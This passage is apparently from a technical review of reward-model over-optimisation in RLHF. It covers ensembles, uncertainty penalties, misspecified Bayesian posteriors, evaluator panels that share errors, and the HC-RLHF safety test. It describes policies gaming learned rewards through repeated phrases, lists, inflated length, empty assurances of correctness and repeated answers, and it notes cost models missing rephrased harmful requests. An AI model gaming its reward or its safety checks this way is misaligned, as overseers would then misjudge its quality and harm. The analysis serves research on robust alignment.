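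The more varied ensembles also chose better answers, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. In best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, 90% of the summaries chosen by the average of five scores beat the reference policy's when the ensemble members differed in pretraining, and 87.3% did when they differed only in fine-tuning. With a single model, the figure was 85.3%.

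Pessimism added little in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The plain average usually did as well, or nearly as well, as the average minus one standard deviation, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. This does not contradict Coste and colleagues, because Eisenstein and colleagues searched at most 64 answers, or 3.2 nats. Hahami and colleagues add that taking the lowest score discards the information in the others.

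In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell as training continued. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, where only the smallest reward models were affected. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on these preference data. Its scores showed more over-optimisation, probably because the first judge shared some of the ensemble's errors.

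They found that policies trained for helpfulness against the ensemble wrote about half of their answers as lists. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

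Policies trained against single members generally changed in the same ways, although only three of the five adopted lists as often. The ensemble runs used the average score, so they do not directly test optimisation against the lowest score. But if every member scores long summaries too highly, the lowest score is also too high.

Disagreement between models can mislead because it doesn't measure the errors they share. Suppose each of five models makes an error with variance 1, where a share c of that variance comes from an error common to all five and the rest is independent. The spread of their scores reflects only the independent part, 1 − c, while the error in their average has variance c + (1 − c)/5.

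| Shared part of the variance | Standard deviation of the scores | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.92 |

As the shared part grows from 20% to 80%, the ensemble's apparent uncertainty falls by half and its actual error rises by half. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that other uncertainty estimates could fail in the same way if they ignore distance from the data.

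### Laplace uncertainty in best-of-n

Yang and colleagues give an example of a policy exploiting an unprotected reward model. The prompt asked for a company that gives back to the community. After long training, the policy's answer degenerated into phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure integrity", repeated with small variations. The learned reward model scored the answer 7.1, but its gold reward was −0.9.

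Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation on a reward model based on a 70-million-parameter language model, using the same gold reward model and the same maximum n for best-of-n sampling as Coste and colleagues. They subtracted either k standard deviations or k times the variance from each score, for a range of values of k. Without the penalty, gold reward fell at the largest values of n. Both versions of the penalty reduced this over-optimisation by similar amounts. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and an ensemble with Laplace uncertainty did better still. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

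Their way of combining the two methods is open to question because it treats the five models' errors as independent, which divides the standard deviation by √5 if the variances are equal. It also leaves out the disagreement between the five mean scores. If the posterior were an equal mixture of the five normal distributions, its variance would be the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Adjusting k can correct the overall scale of the penalty, but it can't restore disagreement that varies between answers.

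### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lowering the scores of uncertain answers is not the only option. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead make it more costly for the policy to favour them, by multiplying the KL penalty by the variance of the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

For a single prompt, setting the derivative to zero gives

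log(π(y) / π₀(y)) = (r − ν)/σ² − 1,

where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The paper's own formula omits ν, which is correct only if all the variances are equal.) As an answer's variance grows, its new probability approaches 1/e, or 37%, of its old one, whatever its score. The policy therefore gains little from an answer that scores highly but has a very uncertain reward.

For each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the weighted one. In one combination, they trained GPT-2, a small policy, with ten reward models and used a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. The average gold reward was 0.31 with the ordinary penalty and 0.34 with the weighted one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the weighted penalty reduced the share of policies that ended up worse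 than the reference policy from 29% to 5%.

The other six combinations are less informative because they don't test how the method handles systematic error. A language model gave each answer a range of scores. The midpoint counted as the true reward, and the training reward was a random number from the range. The error was therefore pure noise of known size, centred on the true reward.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derived their margin from statistical theory. They fitted a last layer with 2,048 weights to about 34,000 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 raters, allowing for differences in the raters' reliability. With enough data, the errors in the fitted weights are approximately normal, so a 95% confidence interval for an answer's reward extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the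 estimate. Their pessimistic best-of-n picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower end. The method is frequentist, but with plenty of data and a correct model it should give much the same margin as a Bayesian last layer.

They tested it on 805 prompts and scored the chosen answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward.

| Answers searched | Gold reward, ordinary best-of-n | Gold reward, pessimistic best-of-n |
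|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic version did slightly better at every size, which Liu, Lu and Sun present as evidence for the method. But both versions peaked at 40 answers and then lost about 50 points by 128, so pessimism did almost nothing to stop the fall.

One likely reason is that the margins barely varied. If every answer to a prompt has the same standard error, subtracting 1.96 standard errors from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, as would any other value of κ. Liu, Lu and Sun give two examples of confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two answers, and both intervals extend 1.16 either side of the estimate. One of the four answers starts as a cocktail recipe and drifts into unrelated messages from strangers, yet the interval for its pair is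 no wider. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that this kind of uncertainty hardly increases for strange text. The raters' preferences may also have differed from the gold reward model's scores, and a standard error does not account for that difference.

The baseline for measuring uncertainty also matters. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) proposes penalising an answer during training according to how its reward distribution compares with those of the policy's recent answers. Those answers change as the policy changes, so the policy might drift slowly away from the original data with little penalty.

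The most varied ensemble in any of these tests had members from four different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward, rather than checking answers against a key. With the Qwen model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion and repeat its final answer many times.

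Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging log-probabilities already lets one low score pull the result down. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the result corresponds to a probability of 31%, whereas the plain average is 75%. The policy still found patterns of argument that most of the evaluators accepted. Accuracy was measured against an answer key, so the failure cannot be an artefact of an imperfect gold reward model. However, the experiment did not include an explicit penalty for disagreement or a rule that takes the lowest score.

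### Whether uncertainty rises with error

A credible region protects against an optimiser only if it widens for the answers on which the reward model is most wrong. A direct test would count how often the gold reward of the answers chosen at each stage of optimisation lies above the learned score minus κσ. Checking coverage on random answers is not enough, as the earlier example of an overly wide prior showed.

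The published experiments offer indirect evidence. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs with clean labels, the variance between ensemble members almost tripled when the policy maximised their average score. With noisy labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5 times. A variance penalty held the increase to about 20%. The policy was evidently moving towards answers the models disagreed on, and the penalty discouraged this. A margin of κσ grows with the standard deviation, however, so a threefold rise in variance increases it by a factor of only 1.7.

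Yang and colleagues observed something similar with Laplace uncertainty, where the penalty on the chosen answers grew with the size of the search. Uncertainty rose in both cases, as it should, but this does not show that it rose enough. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that for some ensembles it does not rise enough, because models that shared pretraining agreed too much about the selected answers.

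On simulated data that matched their model's assumptions, Liu, Lu and Sun found that their 95% intervals contained the true reward between 92% and 95% of the time. They tested this on a few fixed inputs rather than inputs chosen for their high scores.

Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. Ordinary training uses only which answer won, so a pair on which raters would split 51 to 49 can get the same label as one with a 99 to 1 split. The researchers recommend keeping the raters' degree of confidence and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

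### How wide the margins were

The lowest of five normal scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so Coste and colleagues' worst-case rule corresponds to a κ of about 1.16. With 100 models, κ would be only 2.5. The rule prevented over-optimisation up to 8.4 nats, where the worst-case bound from the previous section requires a κ of 4.1. Liu, Lu and Sun's larger κ of 1.96 did not prevent over-optimisation in a search of only 3.9 nats, where the bound requires 2.8.

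The size of κ therefore does not explain which method worked. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold reward model, so the ensemble's errors came mainly from estimation and random label noise. Models trained with different seeds probably make different errors of this kind, so their scores differ. Liu, Lu and Sun used labels from human raters, whose standards differed from those of the gold reward model, and their standard errors covered only the final layer. A small κ can be more effective when σ varies with the error than a large κ when σ hardly varies.

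Most of the successful settings came from tuning, not from a posterior. Coste and colleagues report best-of-n results for the variance weight that performed best, 0.5, and their main reinforcement learning comparison uses the KL penalty that gave each method its best final result. Both choices relied on the gold reward, which a developer would not have in practice. Coste and colleagues also found that many other variance weights worked well, so the advantage from tuning was probably modest. The lowest-score rule has no weight to tune, but its κ depends on how many models the developer can train.

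When theory does supply a variance weight, it can be far from the one used in practice. Hahami and colleagues' formula sets the weight to 1/(2β), which is 50 for a KL penalty β of 0.01. Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, 500 times smaller, in the reinforcement learning runs where they measured the variance. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen weight may be compensating for badly calibrated variances.

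Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound whose multiplier grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and answers, which is enormous for a language model. Their training algorithm omits this multiplier and weights the penalty by the variance alone. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that their method's shortfall shrinks as the data grow, but the proof requires all the weights to lie inside one ellipsoid. For a 95% ellipsoid over 2,048 weights, κ is 46, compared with 1.96 for a single weight.

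## Errors the credible region does not contain

A constraint enforced over a credible region protects against errors only if the true function lies in the region. Whether it does can't be determined from an ensemble's scores alone, because an error that all the members share doesn't make their scores differ. Even with an exact posterior, if the model is wrong, more data can narrow the region without bringing it closer to the truth.

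### What averaging removes and disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a panel of J evaluators, each of which is a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. They put the scores on a common scale and write evaluator j's score for an answer as

score = q + b_j + e_j.

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is an offset shared by every answer to the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between answers. The offset cannot change which answer scores highest, so an optimiser can exploit only e_j.

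In the simplest case, e_j = c + u_j, where c is an error common to all the evaluators and the u_j are independent of c and of each other. As with the five reward models in the earlier example, averaging reduces only the u_j, and disagreement measures only the u_j. For J evaluators,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If disagreement is the mean squared distance between the scores and their average, and the offsets are the same for all evaluators,

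expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

If four evaluators' errors each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the shared part of the error, c, and the individual part, u, both have variance 0.5. The average's error then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, compared with 0.25 if the errors were independent. The panel is therefore as accurate as 1/0.625 = 1.6 independent evaluators, and adding more evaluators of the same kind could never raise that number above 2. Expected disagreement is 0.375, half of what independent evaluators would show.

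A developer who assumed independence would infer from this disagreement that the average's error has a variance of 0.5/4 = 0.125. With κ = 1.645, the margin would be 0.58. The true standard deviation is 0.79, so if the errors are normal, this margin covers only 77% of randomly chosen answers. A best-of-32 search that selected on error alone would select answers whose errors average 1.64, nearly three times the margin.

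### Why scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the evaluators' scores can recover the shared error. Take any function h of the answer that averages zero over the answers the generator produces. Suppose that true quality is q + h instead of q, and that each evaluator's error is e_j − h instead of e_j. The scores become

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

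which is what they were before. Every statistic computed from the scores is unchanged, including their minimum, their variance and their correlations, yet the shared error has changed by h. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the panel or an extra assumption.

For instance, suppose half the answers are lists and all four evaluators score lists two points higher than plain text. Lists may really be two points better, or the two formats may be equally good and the evaluators may all overrate lists. The scores fit both explanations equally well.

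Bayesian reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty, because the width of the credible region depends on an assumption that the scores cannot test. Suppose a developer's prior gives quality, q, a variance of 1 and the shared error, c, a variance of 0.5, with both normal and independent. Scores from unlimited evaluators would determine q + c exactly, but not q and c separately, and the posterior standard deviation of q would still be 0.58. A prior with variances of 1.4 and 0.1 predicts the same distribution of scores but gives a standard deviation of 0.31. With no shared error in the prior, the region would shrink to a single point.

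### An audit of five reward models

To see how large the shared part is in practice, Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters, generated up to 32 answers to each prompt. Afrin and Shihab used a sixth reward model, based on Llama, as a proxy for true quality.

A panel of four models drawn from all three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators. Compared with a single model, it overstated the chosen answer's quality by 33% less for one generator and 46% less for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best of the 32 answers fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. These comparisons are rough because the panels differed in both size and membership.

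The figure of 1.5 is also uncertain, because the sixth model, a Llama model, makes errors of its own. Subtracting its score from every evaluator's score adds the same error to all the differences, which makes it indistinguishable from an error the evaluators share. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, a reference whose own error had a variance of 0.5 gave an estimate of 1.12. The panel may therefore be worth more than 1.5 evaluators. It may also be worth less, because the subtraction removes any flaw that the Llama model shares with the panel. Larger models seem to have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven families provided only about two independent votes.

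Another test used school mathematics problems, with an answer key in place of the sixth model. The smaller generator wrote 32 answers to each problem, and six rules chose among them using the scores of all five reward models. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single model, picked on separate data | 9 |
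| CARE, which models the sources of shared error | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Average weighted to reduce error variance | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the plain average, and every rule missed at least 31 of the 44 problems it could have got right. The full panel beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

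Afrin and Shihab also computed a certificate, an upper limit on how much quality a search of a given size could lose. They estimated the variance of the panel's error from pairs of answers to the same problem, using the answer key and one outside reward model, then added an allowance for sampling error. With 80 pairs, the variance estimate was typically 0.017 and the allowance was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size, the limit on lost quality was 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was valid but uninformative because no choice could lose more than that. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

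The certificate and the comparison of rules are both based on one task and one generator, which got only 3% of its answers right. The searches stopped at 32 answers, or 2.5 nats. The algebra applies to evaluators of any size, but the audit provides little evidence of how large shared errors are for bigger models, open-ended tasks or longer searches.

### A posterior that narrows around the wrong value

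Even an exact posterior goes wrong when no parameter value gives the truth, so an ensemble's failures need not come from approximating the posterior roughly. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates, as data accumulate, on the value θ* whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in KL divergence (reviewed in Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). θ* need not be the quantity the developer wanted.

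Suppose answer A is better than answer B by a true Bradley–Terry difference of 3, so an attentive rater prefers A 95% of the time. If one vote in ten comes from someone who clicks at random, A wins 90.7% of the votes, which corresponds to a difference of 2.28. A posterior that does not account for random clicking concentrates around 2.28 instead of 3 as votes accumulate.

| Votes | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from 2.28 to the truth, in standard deviations |
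|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 21 |

A 95% interval misses the true difference more than half the time with 100 votes and almost always with 1,000. The κ needed for the interval to include the true difference grows with the square root of the number of votes, so any fixed κ is too small once there are enough votes. If the votes were about harm, the cost model would understate by 0.72 how much more harmful A is than B.

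The posterior can also have the wrong width, even when θ* is the right value. Suppose 100 votes on a pair come from 20 raters who each cast the same vote five times. The posterior is computed as if all 100 votes were independent, but they carry only as much information as 20 independent votes. The estimate's real variance is therefore five times the posterior variance, and a 95% interval covers the true value only 62% of the time.

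Bochkina gives the general formula. Let D be the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at θ* and V the variance of its gradient. With plenty of data, the posterior covariance is D⁻¹, but the estimate's actual covariance is D⁻¹VD⁻¹, the sandwich covariance. The two agree when the model is correct, because D then equals V. In the repeated-votes example, V is 5D.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, conclude from this mismatch that credible sets are not valid confidence sets when the model is wrong. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that such sets can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

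Some repairs adjust the width of the credible region. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level, and compares ways of setting a learning rate, a power to which the likelihood is raised. The repeated votes require a posterior variance five times larger, which a power of 1/5 would give when the data dominate the prior. *Variational bagging* (2025) proposes making uncertainty estimates more robust through bagging, which refits a model to resampled versions of the data. Neither repair would help much with the random clicks, because the posterior is centred on the wrong value and resampled votes contain the same share of clicks.

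### Coverage in very flexible models

A credible region can miss the true function even when the designer guards against misspecification by using a model flexible enough to represent any plausible function.

Suppose the reward depends on one feature of an answer, such as its length. The reward function can be written as a sum of waves, where θ₁ is the size of the slowest wave and later coefficients describe finer and finer detail. In the standard test case, the data give each coefficient plus independent normal noise of variance 1/n, where n plays the part of the sample size. The prior for θᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance

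1/i^(1+2α).

A larger α corresponds to a prior belief that the function is smoother. The posterior variance of θᵢ is 1/(n + i^(1+2α)), so the data determine the early coefficients and the prior determines the late ones.

Suppose the true coefficients are θᵢ = 1/i and the developer chooses α = 1, which makes the prior too smooth. With n = 10,000, the 95% credible ball around the posterior mean has a radius of about 0.06, but the true coefficients lie about 0.20 from the centre, or 3.3 times the radius. With n = 1,000,000, the radius is 0.012 and the distance is 0.090, a ratio of 7.6. The error shrinks with more data, but more slowly than the region does, and coverage is practically zero in both cases. The excess error is in the fine detail, which is negligible under the prior.

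With the rougher prior (α = 0.25) and n = 10,000, the region's radius is 0.34, nearly six times the radius under the smooth prior. The truth is again about 0.20 from the centre, so the region contains it.

Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, points out that the agreement between credible and confidence sets when data are plentiful fails even in the simplest models with infinitely many parameters. A neural network has finitely many weights, but a reward model with billions of weights trained on 100,000 comparisons has far too few data to count as plentiful for each weight.

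Cox (1993) showed in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* that coverage can fail even for functions drawn from the prior. For almost every such function, coverage tends to exceed the stated level, yet as the data grow it falls below any given positive number infinitely often. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a correct posterior gives the stated coverage, because that argument is about coverage averaged over the prior. At any given sample size, only a small share of functions have very low coverage, but which functions these are changes as the sample grows.

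An accurate estimate does not guarantee good coverage either. *Nonparametric Bayesian analysis of the compound Poisson prior for support boundary recovery* (Reiß and Schmidt-Hieber, 2018) studies the lower boundary of a cloud of points, using a prior that generates step functions. When the true boundary is a straight line, the posterior approaches it at the best possible rate, but the coverage of credible sets for the boundary's average height tends to zero. When the true boundary is a step function, the paper obtains intervals with the right coverage. Safety constraints also concern an average, the policy's average cost, so accurate predictions on test data are weak evidence that the region for that average is wide enough.

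### Which truths escape

The rougher prior worked in the example because its smoothness was chosen using knowledge of the true function. A common alternative is to estimate the smoothness, α, from the data by choosing the value that makes the data most probable. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) prove in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets* that the resulting credible region still fails to contain some true functions, and they construct one such function.

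The function they construct has long runs of zero coefficients followed by nonzero ones. At any sample size, coefficients beyond some point can't be distinguished from noise. If that point falls at the end of a run of zeros, the function looks smoother than it is. The method then picks too large an α and makes the region too narrow. Along a suitable sequence of sample sizes, coverage tends to zero, even if the developer enlarges the region by a slowly growing factor.

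Coverage can be rescued for functions with what Szabó and colleagues call a polished tail. With typical constants, the condition is that for some L₀ and every N above a starting point,

sum of θᵢ² for all i ≥ N ≤ L₀ · (sum of θᵢ² for i from N to 2N).

The condition limits the remaining detail in a function to a fixed multiple, L₀, of the detail in the next block. The coefficients 1/i satisfy this with L₀ = 2. For given constants, there is a factor L such that the credible ball, enlarged L times, has coverage tending to 1 for every function that meets the condition. The enlarged ball is still close to the smallest size any method could achieve.

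Szabó and colleagues argue that the exceptions are few. Each prior in their family gives probability one to functions with polished tails, and leaving out the exceptions hardly makes estimation easier. This should reassure anyone who believes the prior, but judgements of harm need not be so regular. The earlier example of bomb-making instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space resembles a function with gaps, because the model's error on that style can't be detected from its behaviour on ordinary answers.

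No method, Bayesian or frequentist, can in general produce a region that always covers the true function and is also as small as that function's smoothness allows. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets"*, explains that such a region would amount to a test of whether the function is smooth. No such test exists in general, because noise in the data can mask roughness.

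Nickl also warns that the ball measures distance over the whole function, so it can contain the truth even when, on some short interval, the truth lies outside the band of functions drawn from the posterior. Most practical methods enforce a constraint only on posterior samples, so a policy can concentrate its answers on such an interval, where none of the samples shows the error.

### What each repair has to know

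**Enlarging the region.** Szabó and colleagues prove that a suitable enlargement factor L exists, but Nickl objects that in applications nobody knows how to choose it. L depends on how polished the unseen tail is. In the simplest version of their model, with blocks running from N to 2N, the proof shows that for very large samples a factor of 24 is enough if α is at most 1, and 576 if α is at most 2. Factors of that size would leave few policies that satisfy the constraint.

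Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, gives a method that applies to a much wider range of models. It assigns a neighbourhood to every parameter value and adds to the credible region every value whose neighbourhood overlaps the region. Suppose the region leaves out a share a of the posterior, and the neighbourhood of the true value has prior probability b. Averaged over the prior, the region misses the parameter value with probability a, so averaged over the neighbourhood alone, it misses with probability at most a/b. If data generated by the values in the neighbourhood look enough like data generated by the true value, the chance that the region fails to overlap the neighbourhood is also about a/b or less. Whenever they do overlap, the enlarged region contains the true value.

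With b = 10%, a 99.9% region would have a failure probability of about 1%. With b equal to one in a million, a 95% region gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's theorem has the same trade-off, since its credible set also had to leave out far less probability than the prior gave to the model that mattered. The developer has to know a lower limit on b and fix the size of the neighbourhoods before seeing the data. The proof also assumes that the model is correct for some parameter value, so it gives no protection against the random clicks unless the model includes them.

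**Using a richer prior.** In the wave example, a prior rougher than the truth restored coverage, but choosing such a prior requires knowing a limit on how rough the truth can be. Rousseau and Szabo (2016), in *Asymptotic Frequentist Coverage Properties of Bayesian Credible Sets for Sieve Priors*, note that this limit is generally unknown. They choose the model's size from the data and allow the truth to lie outside every finite model. Their enlarged credible regions have good coverage if the error of the model's best approximation to the truth shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time the model grows by a fixed factor.

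That condition fits errors caused by a network that is too small, but not errors caused by a wrong assumption about how raters choose, because a larger network trained with the same Bradley–Terry formula would still converge to 2.28 instead of 3. A developer who suspected random clicking could add a parameter for it. A parameter for error shared by all evaluators is harder to add, because their scores contain no information about its size. CARE avoids this problem by assuming a particular structure for the shared error, but it did no better than the plain average in Afrin and Shihab's audit.

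An independent measure of quality can reveal an error that the whole panel shares, provided the developer knows that the measure doesn't share it too. Afrin and Shihab show that two imperfect measures are enough if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. In one simulation, where the correct variance was 0.625, using one noisy measure gave 1.12 and using two gave 0.62.

Real measures may not meet this condition. The same researchers compared two outside reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one must have been a poor guide to quality there, and we cannot tell which from their scores. Human raters are a better reference for some errors, but not for those that arise because people prefer answers that merely look right.

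The developer also has to decide which answers to check. Disagreement among the evaluators does not point to the errors they share, so choosing answers by disagreement may miss those errors. In a pilot with three training runs, Afrin and Shihab used the panel to label prompts with high disagreement and trained a policy on the results. An outside judge scored this policy 0.023 higher than one trained using random prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

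Outside checks need the least data when they test a single finished policy. The 100,000 pairs were needed to set a limit before the search that would hold for whichever answer the search returned. Checking 80 of the finished policy's answers against an exact answer key would measure its accuracy to within about 11 percentage points. The developer needs fresh prompts for this check, and reusing the results to pick the best of many policies would bring back the optimiser's curse.

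## Safety constraints with certified confidence, in practice

HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, tests a finished language model on fresh prompts. It releases the model only if the average score from a learned cost model is below a limit with a stated confidence, such as 90%. The bound allows for the chance that the test drew easy prompts or lucky answers, but not for errors in the cost model, which are the errors an optimiser exploits. Some methods from robotics do bound the error in the constraint itself. In tests of SafeOpt, the best known of these, a commonly used margin led to unsafe trials in 4% of runs on average and 29% on the hardest problem.

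### A test on held-out prompts

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues introduced HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. It follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019 for algorithms that must respect a limit with high probability. Let g measure how unsafe a model is, with g ≤ 0 counting as safe. An algorithm that turns data D into a model is Seldonian if

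P(g(model trained on D) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses δ, the allowed probability of failure, and doesn't need to know the distribution of the data. When there is too little data to support a confident answer, the algorithm can return "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. The developer might then go back to an older model.

In HC-RLHF, D is a set of prompts and g is the policy's average learned cost minus the limit C. The method has four steps:

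1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a policy for high reward under a tightened cost constraint.
3. Generate the finished policy's answers to the test prompts, score them with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Release the policy if the bound is at or below C. Otherwise return no solution.

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test. If the m test answers have mean cost c̄ and standard deviation s, it is

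U = c̄ + t · s/√m,

where t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 0.2.

Training needs a margin of its own, because a policy that only just met the limit would probably fail the test. The tightened constraint is c̄ + k·s ≤ C, with

k = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch (the two t values differ slightly because the samples differ in size). Chittepu and colleagues found by experiment that the multipliers 4 and 2 worked well. They inflate the margin because training evaluates many policies on the same prompts, which makes the chosen one look safer than it is. If B is 128, the number of answers their four processors handled together at each step, k is about 0.5. For a standard deviation of 10 the training margin is then 5, about 25 times the margin in the test, so a policy that meets the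 training constraint should pass easily.

Both margins depend on how much the cost varies between answers, whereas the tightening factor κ in earlier sections multiplied the uncertainty about the cost function.

The proof is short. Suppose HC-RLHF releases an unsafe policy. Then the policy's average learned cost is above C, but U is not, so the upper bound has failed. A valid 90% bound fails at most 10% of the time, and therefore HC-RLHF releases an unsafe policy in at most 10% of runs. The length of the search in step 2 makes no difference, because the policy is fixed before it meets the test prompts. (The published proof forgets to subtract C from the test scores, which matters only when C is not zero and is easy to correct.)

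The t-test also requires the mean cost to be roughly normal, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts. If the costs have known limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without this assumption. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin would be 0.68 instead of 0.2.

This guarantee is frequentist and involves no credible region. It limits how often the method releases an unsafe policy across all runs, including those that return nothing, so it doesn't limit the share of released policies that are unsafe. If training always produces slightly unsafe policies, the test rejects at least 90% of them, as guaranteed, but every policy that passes is unsafe. Under the Bayesian argument with four premises, at least 95% of accepted policies are safe, but only if the prior is right. Retrying after a rejection also weakens the frequentist guarantee. If a developer trains ten barely unsafe policies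 and tests each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%.

### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues measured the failure rate on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of their three models, with C = 0 and δ = 0.1. They ran 30 trials, each with 1,000 prompts resampled from the same data. All 30 resulting policies passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set.

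A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 independent trials, so the result weakly supports the guarantee. It is little evidence of whether the test itself works, because the test never had a bad policy to reject. The wide training margin is probably the main reason there were no failures.

A second experiment varied the limit. It used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. The table shows whether the average learned cost on held-out prompts met each limit.

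| Limit C | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Each entry comes from a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues caution cannot establish a failure rate. One would expect this pattern, since Safe RLHF trains to the limit without a margin.

They also compared the two methods using an outside judge, which they identify as GPT-4 in the main text but as GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in the appendix. The figures below are for the Llama model.

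| Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF preferred | Tie | Safe RLHF preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related prompts, overall quality | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The Qwen2.5 model gave similar results. The gain in helpfulness is clear, but with 100 prompts, the gain in harmlessness, which the constraint is supposed to secure, is borderline distinguishable from chance. For all three models, the learned cost model classified at least 97% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. The judge's comparisons measure something different, so they cannot confirm or refute that figure, but they are the only part of the evaluation that doesn't rely on the learned cost model.

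### Why the certificate misses errors in the cost model

A policy's true average cost is the sum of two parts:

true average cost = average learned cost + average amount by which the cost model understates harm.

HC-RLHF bounds only the sampling error in the average learned cost. Suppose that average is −0.5 and the test margin is 0.2, so the policy passes a limit of 0. If the cost model understates harm by 1 on this policy's answers, the true average is 0.5 and the policy is unsafe. Using a hundred times as many test prompts would shrink the margin to 0.02 but leave the understatement at 1.

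Training makes such an understatement more likely, because the policy learns from the same cost model that later tests it. An answer that the model wrongly scores as harmless helps the policy in both training and the test. The 30 trials could not have revealed this, because the same cost model also scored the answers to the new prompts in the large held-out set.

The limit itself is also hard to interpret. Safe RLHF uses loss terms to fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out, and comparisons alone cannot fix it. As a result, neither a limit of 0 nor a limit of −12 corresponds to a fixed level of harm.

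The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that it can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

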